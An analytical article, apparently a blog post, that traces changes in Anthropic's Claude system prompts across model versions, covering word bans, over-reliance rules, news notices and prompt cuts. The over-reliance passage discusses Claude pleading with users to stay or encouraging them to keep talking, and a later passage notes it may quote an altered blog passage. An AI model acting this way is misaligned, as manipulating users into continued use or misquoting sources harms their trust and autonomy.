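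Several smaller additions seem to correct observed behavior. Anthropic tells Claude that "Done." is not enough of a reply after it has used a tool, and that it must not guess a person's name from an email address. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to refuse advice on illegal drug doses even when the person said they wanted to reduce harm. The new version still rules out this advice but lists three harm-reduction websites. Willison checked the earlier prompts with a script and found that these were the first web addresses outside Anthropic's own sites.

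### Rules that came and went

The ban on the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" was in the prompt for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and disappeared with Opus 4.7 in April. Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused them. Six weeks later, Anthropic again banned "genuinely" and "honestly" for Opus 4.8, and banned "actually" instead of "straightforward".

| Rule | Opus 4.7, April | Opus 4.8, May | Fable 5, June | Opus 5, July | Fable 5.1, September |
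|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "genuinely" or "honestly" | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No pet names unless asked | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| No encouraging over-reliance | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No lists in reports unless asked | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No emojis unless the person asks or uses one | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The ban grew from seven words for Opus 4.8 to 34 for Opus 5 because Anthropic added an explanation that Claude is honest by default and that such words can make it sound insincere. Breunig calls the same rule in Fable 5.1 a good example of a hotfix, and guesses that the habit was hard to train away or that someone reported it too late.

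The table fits his theory if each model has its own habits. A rule can then disappear with one model and come back with the next, even if nobody has changed their mind about the behavior. The ban on pet names, which lasted for only one of these models, is the clearest example. But Opus 4.7 came out between two models whose prompts banned certain words, and its November prompt still doesn't have that ban. Either Opus 4.7 uses those words less often, or Anthropic considered the problem too small to fix there.

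Anthropic left the paragraph on over-reliance out of the Opus 5 prompt in July, more than five weeks before it released Fable 5.1, whose prompt also omits it. Both prompts keep a related rule that Claude must not ask people to stay when they are ready to end a conversation.

This remaining rule partly addresses Breunig's worry that Anthropic removed the paragraph because it reduced use of Claude. The prompt still forbids Claude from pleading with someone who wants to leave, but it no longer stops Claude from encouraging people to continue if they haven't said they want to leave.

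### Notices about recent events

Factual notices can also become unnecessary when a newer model's knowledge covers the fact. In autumn 2025, the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ended in January 2025, included a notice that Donald Trump was president. The notice was also in the Opus 4.6 prompt, but Anthropic dropped it for Opus 4.7, whose knowledge extends to January 2026. Willison attributes the deletion to that later cutoff.

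The notice about the US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 met a similar need, because Anthropic suspended the two models in June 2026 and Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May. The notice is a 140-word paragraph in Opus 5's prompt, about half facts and half instructions. Willison (2026) reads it as a way to stop Claude from giving incorrect answers about the suspension.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to deny that the suspension happened, similar to its 2024 rule telling Sonnet 3.5 not to call recent news unverified. The notice is explicitly linked to the suspension, but the suspension was a government restriction on two models, not a mistake by Claude.

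The prompt for Fable 5.1, whose knowledge extends to the end of June, doesn't have the notice. The prompt for Opus 4.7 doesn't have it either, although that model's knowledge ends earlier than Opus 5's. One reason for the difference may be that Anthropic sends some risky Fable requests to Opus 5, so people who chose Fable can end up talking to Opus 5 and may ask it what happened.

A separate passage in the Opus 5 prompt explains this redirection, but Anthropic has not kept it fully up to date. On November 9, five months after Fable 5 launched, it still called the arrangement "very recent". It also lets Claude cite a passage from a company blog post that names Opus 5 as the model answering redirected requests, but Anthropic's launch post names Opus 4.8. If Anthropic changed the name only in the prompt, Claude may be giving people an altered quotation.

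### Cuts in unpublished prompts

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction with Claude Code, cutting its prompt by over 80%. According to Copes, the company had found that its instructions conflicted, and it later added at least one rule back. The cut suggests that newer models can do some work with far fewer instructions, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could safely remove the same share of the chat prompt, which has to cover questions about suicide and elections as well as code. In its report on Opus 5, Anthropic says that the chat prompt's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with using it through the API without a system prompt.

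Some rules in the leaked Fable 5.1 prompt got shorter and others got longer. Breunig found that Anthropic had replaced a 116-word rule on how many searches to make with 17 words telling Claude to use as many as it needs. He suggests that newer models follow instructions more closely, so they may have taken the old numbers too literally. In the same prompt, a 14-word item on financial details that Claude should treat as sensitive grew to 64 words, with exceptions that let it remember things like rent payments and savings goals. Breunig thinks enough requests had gone wrong to justify the rewrite, though he doesn't point to a particular incident.
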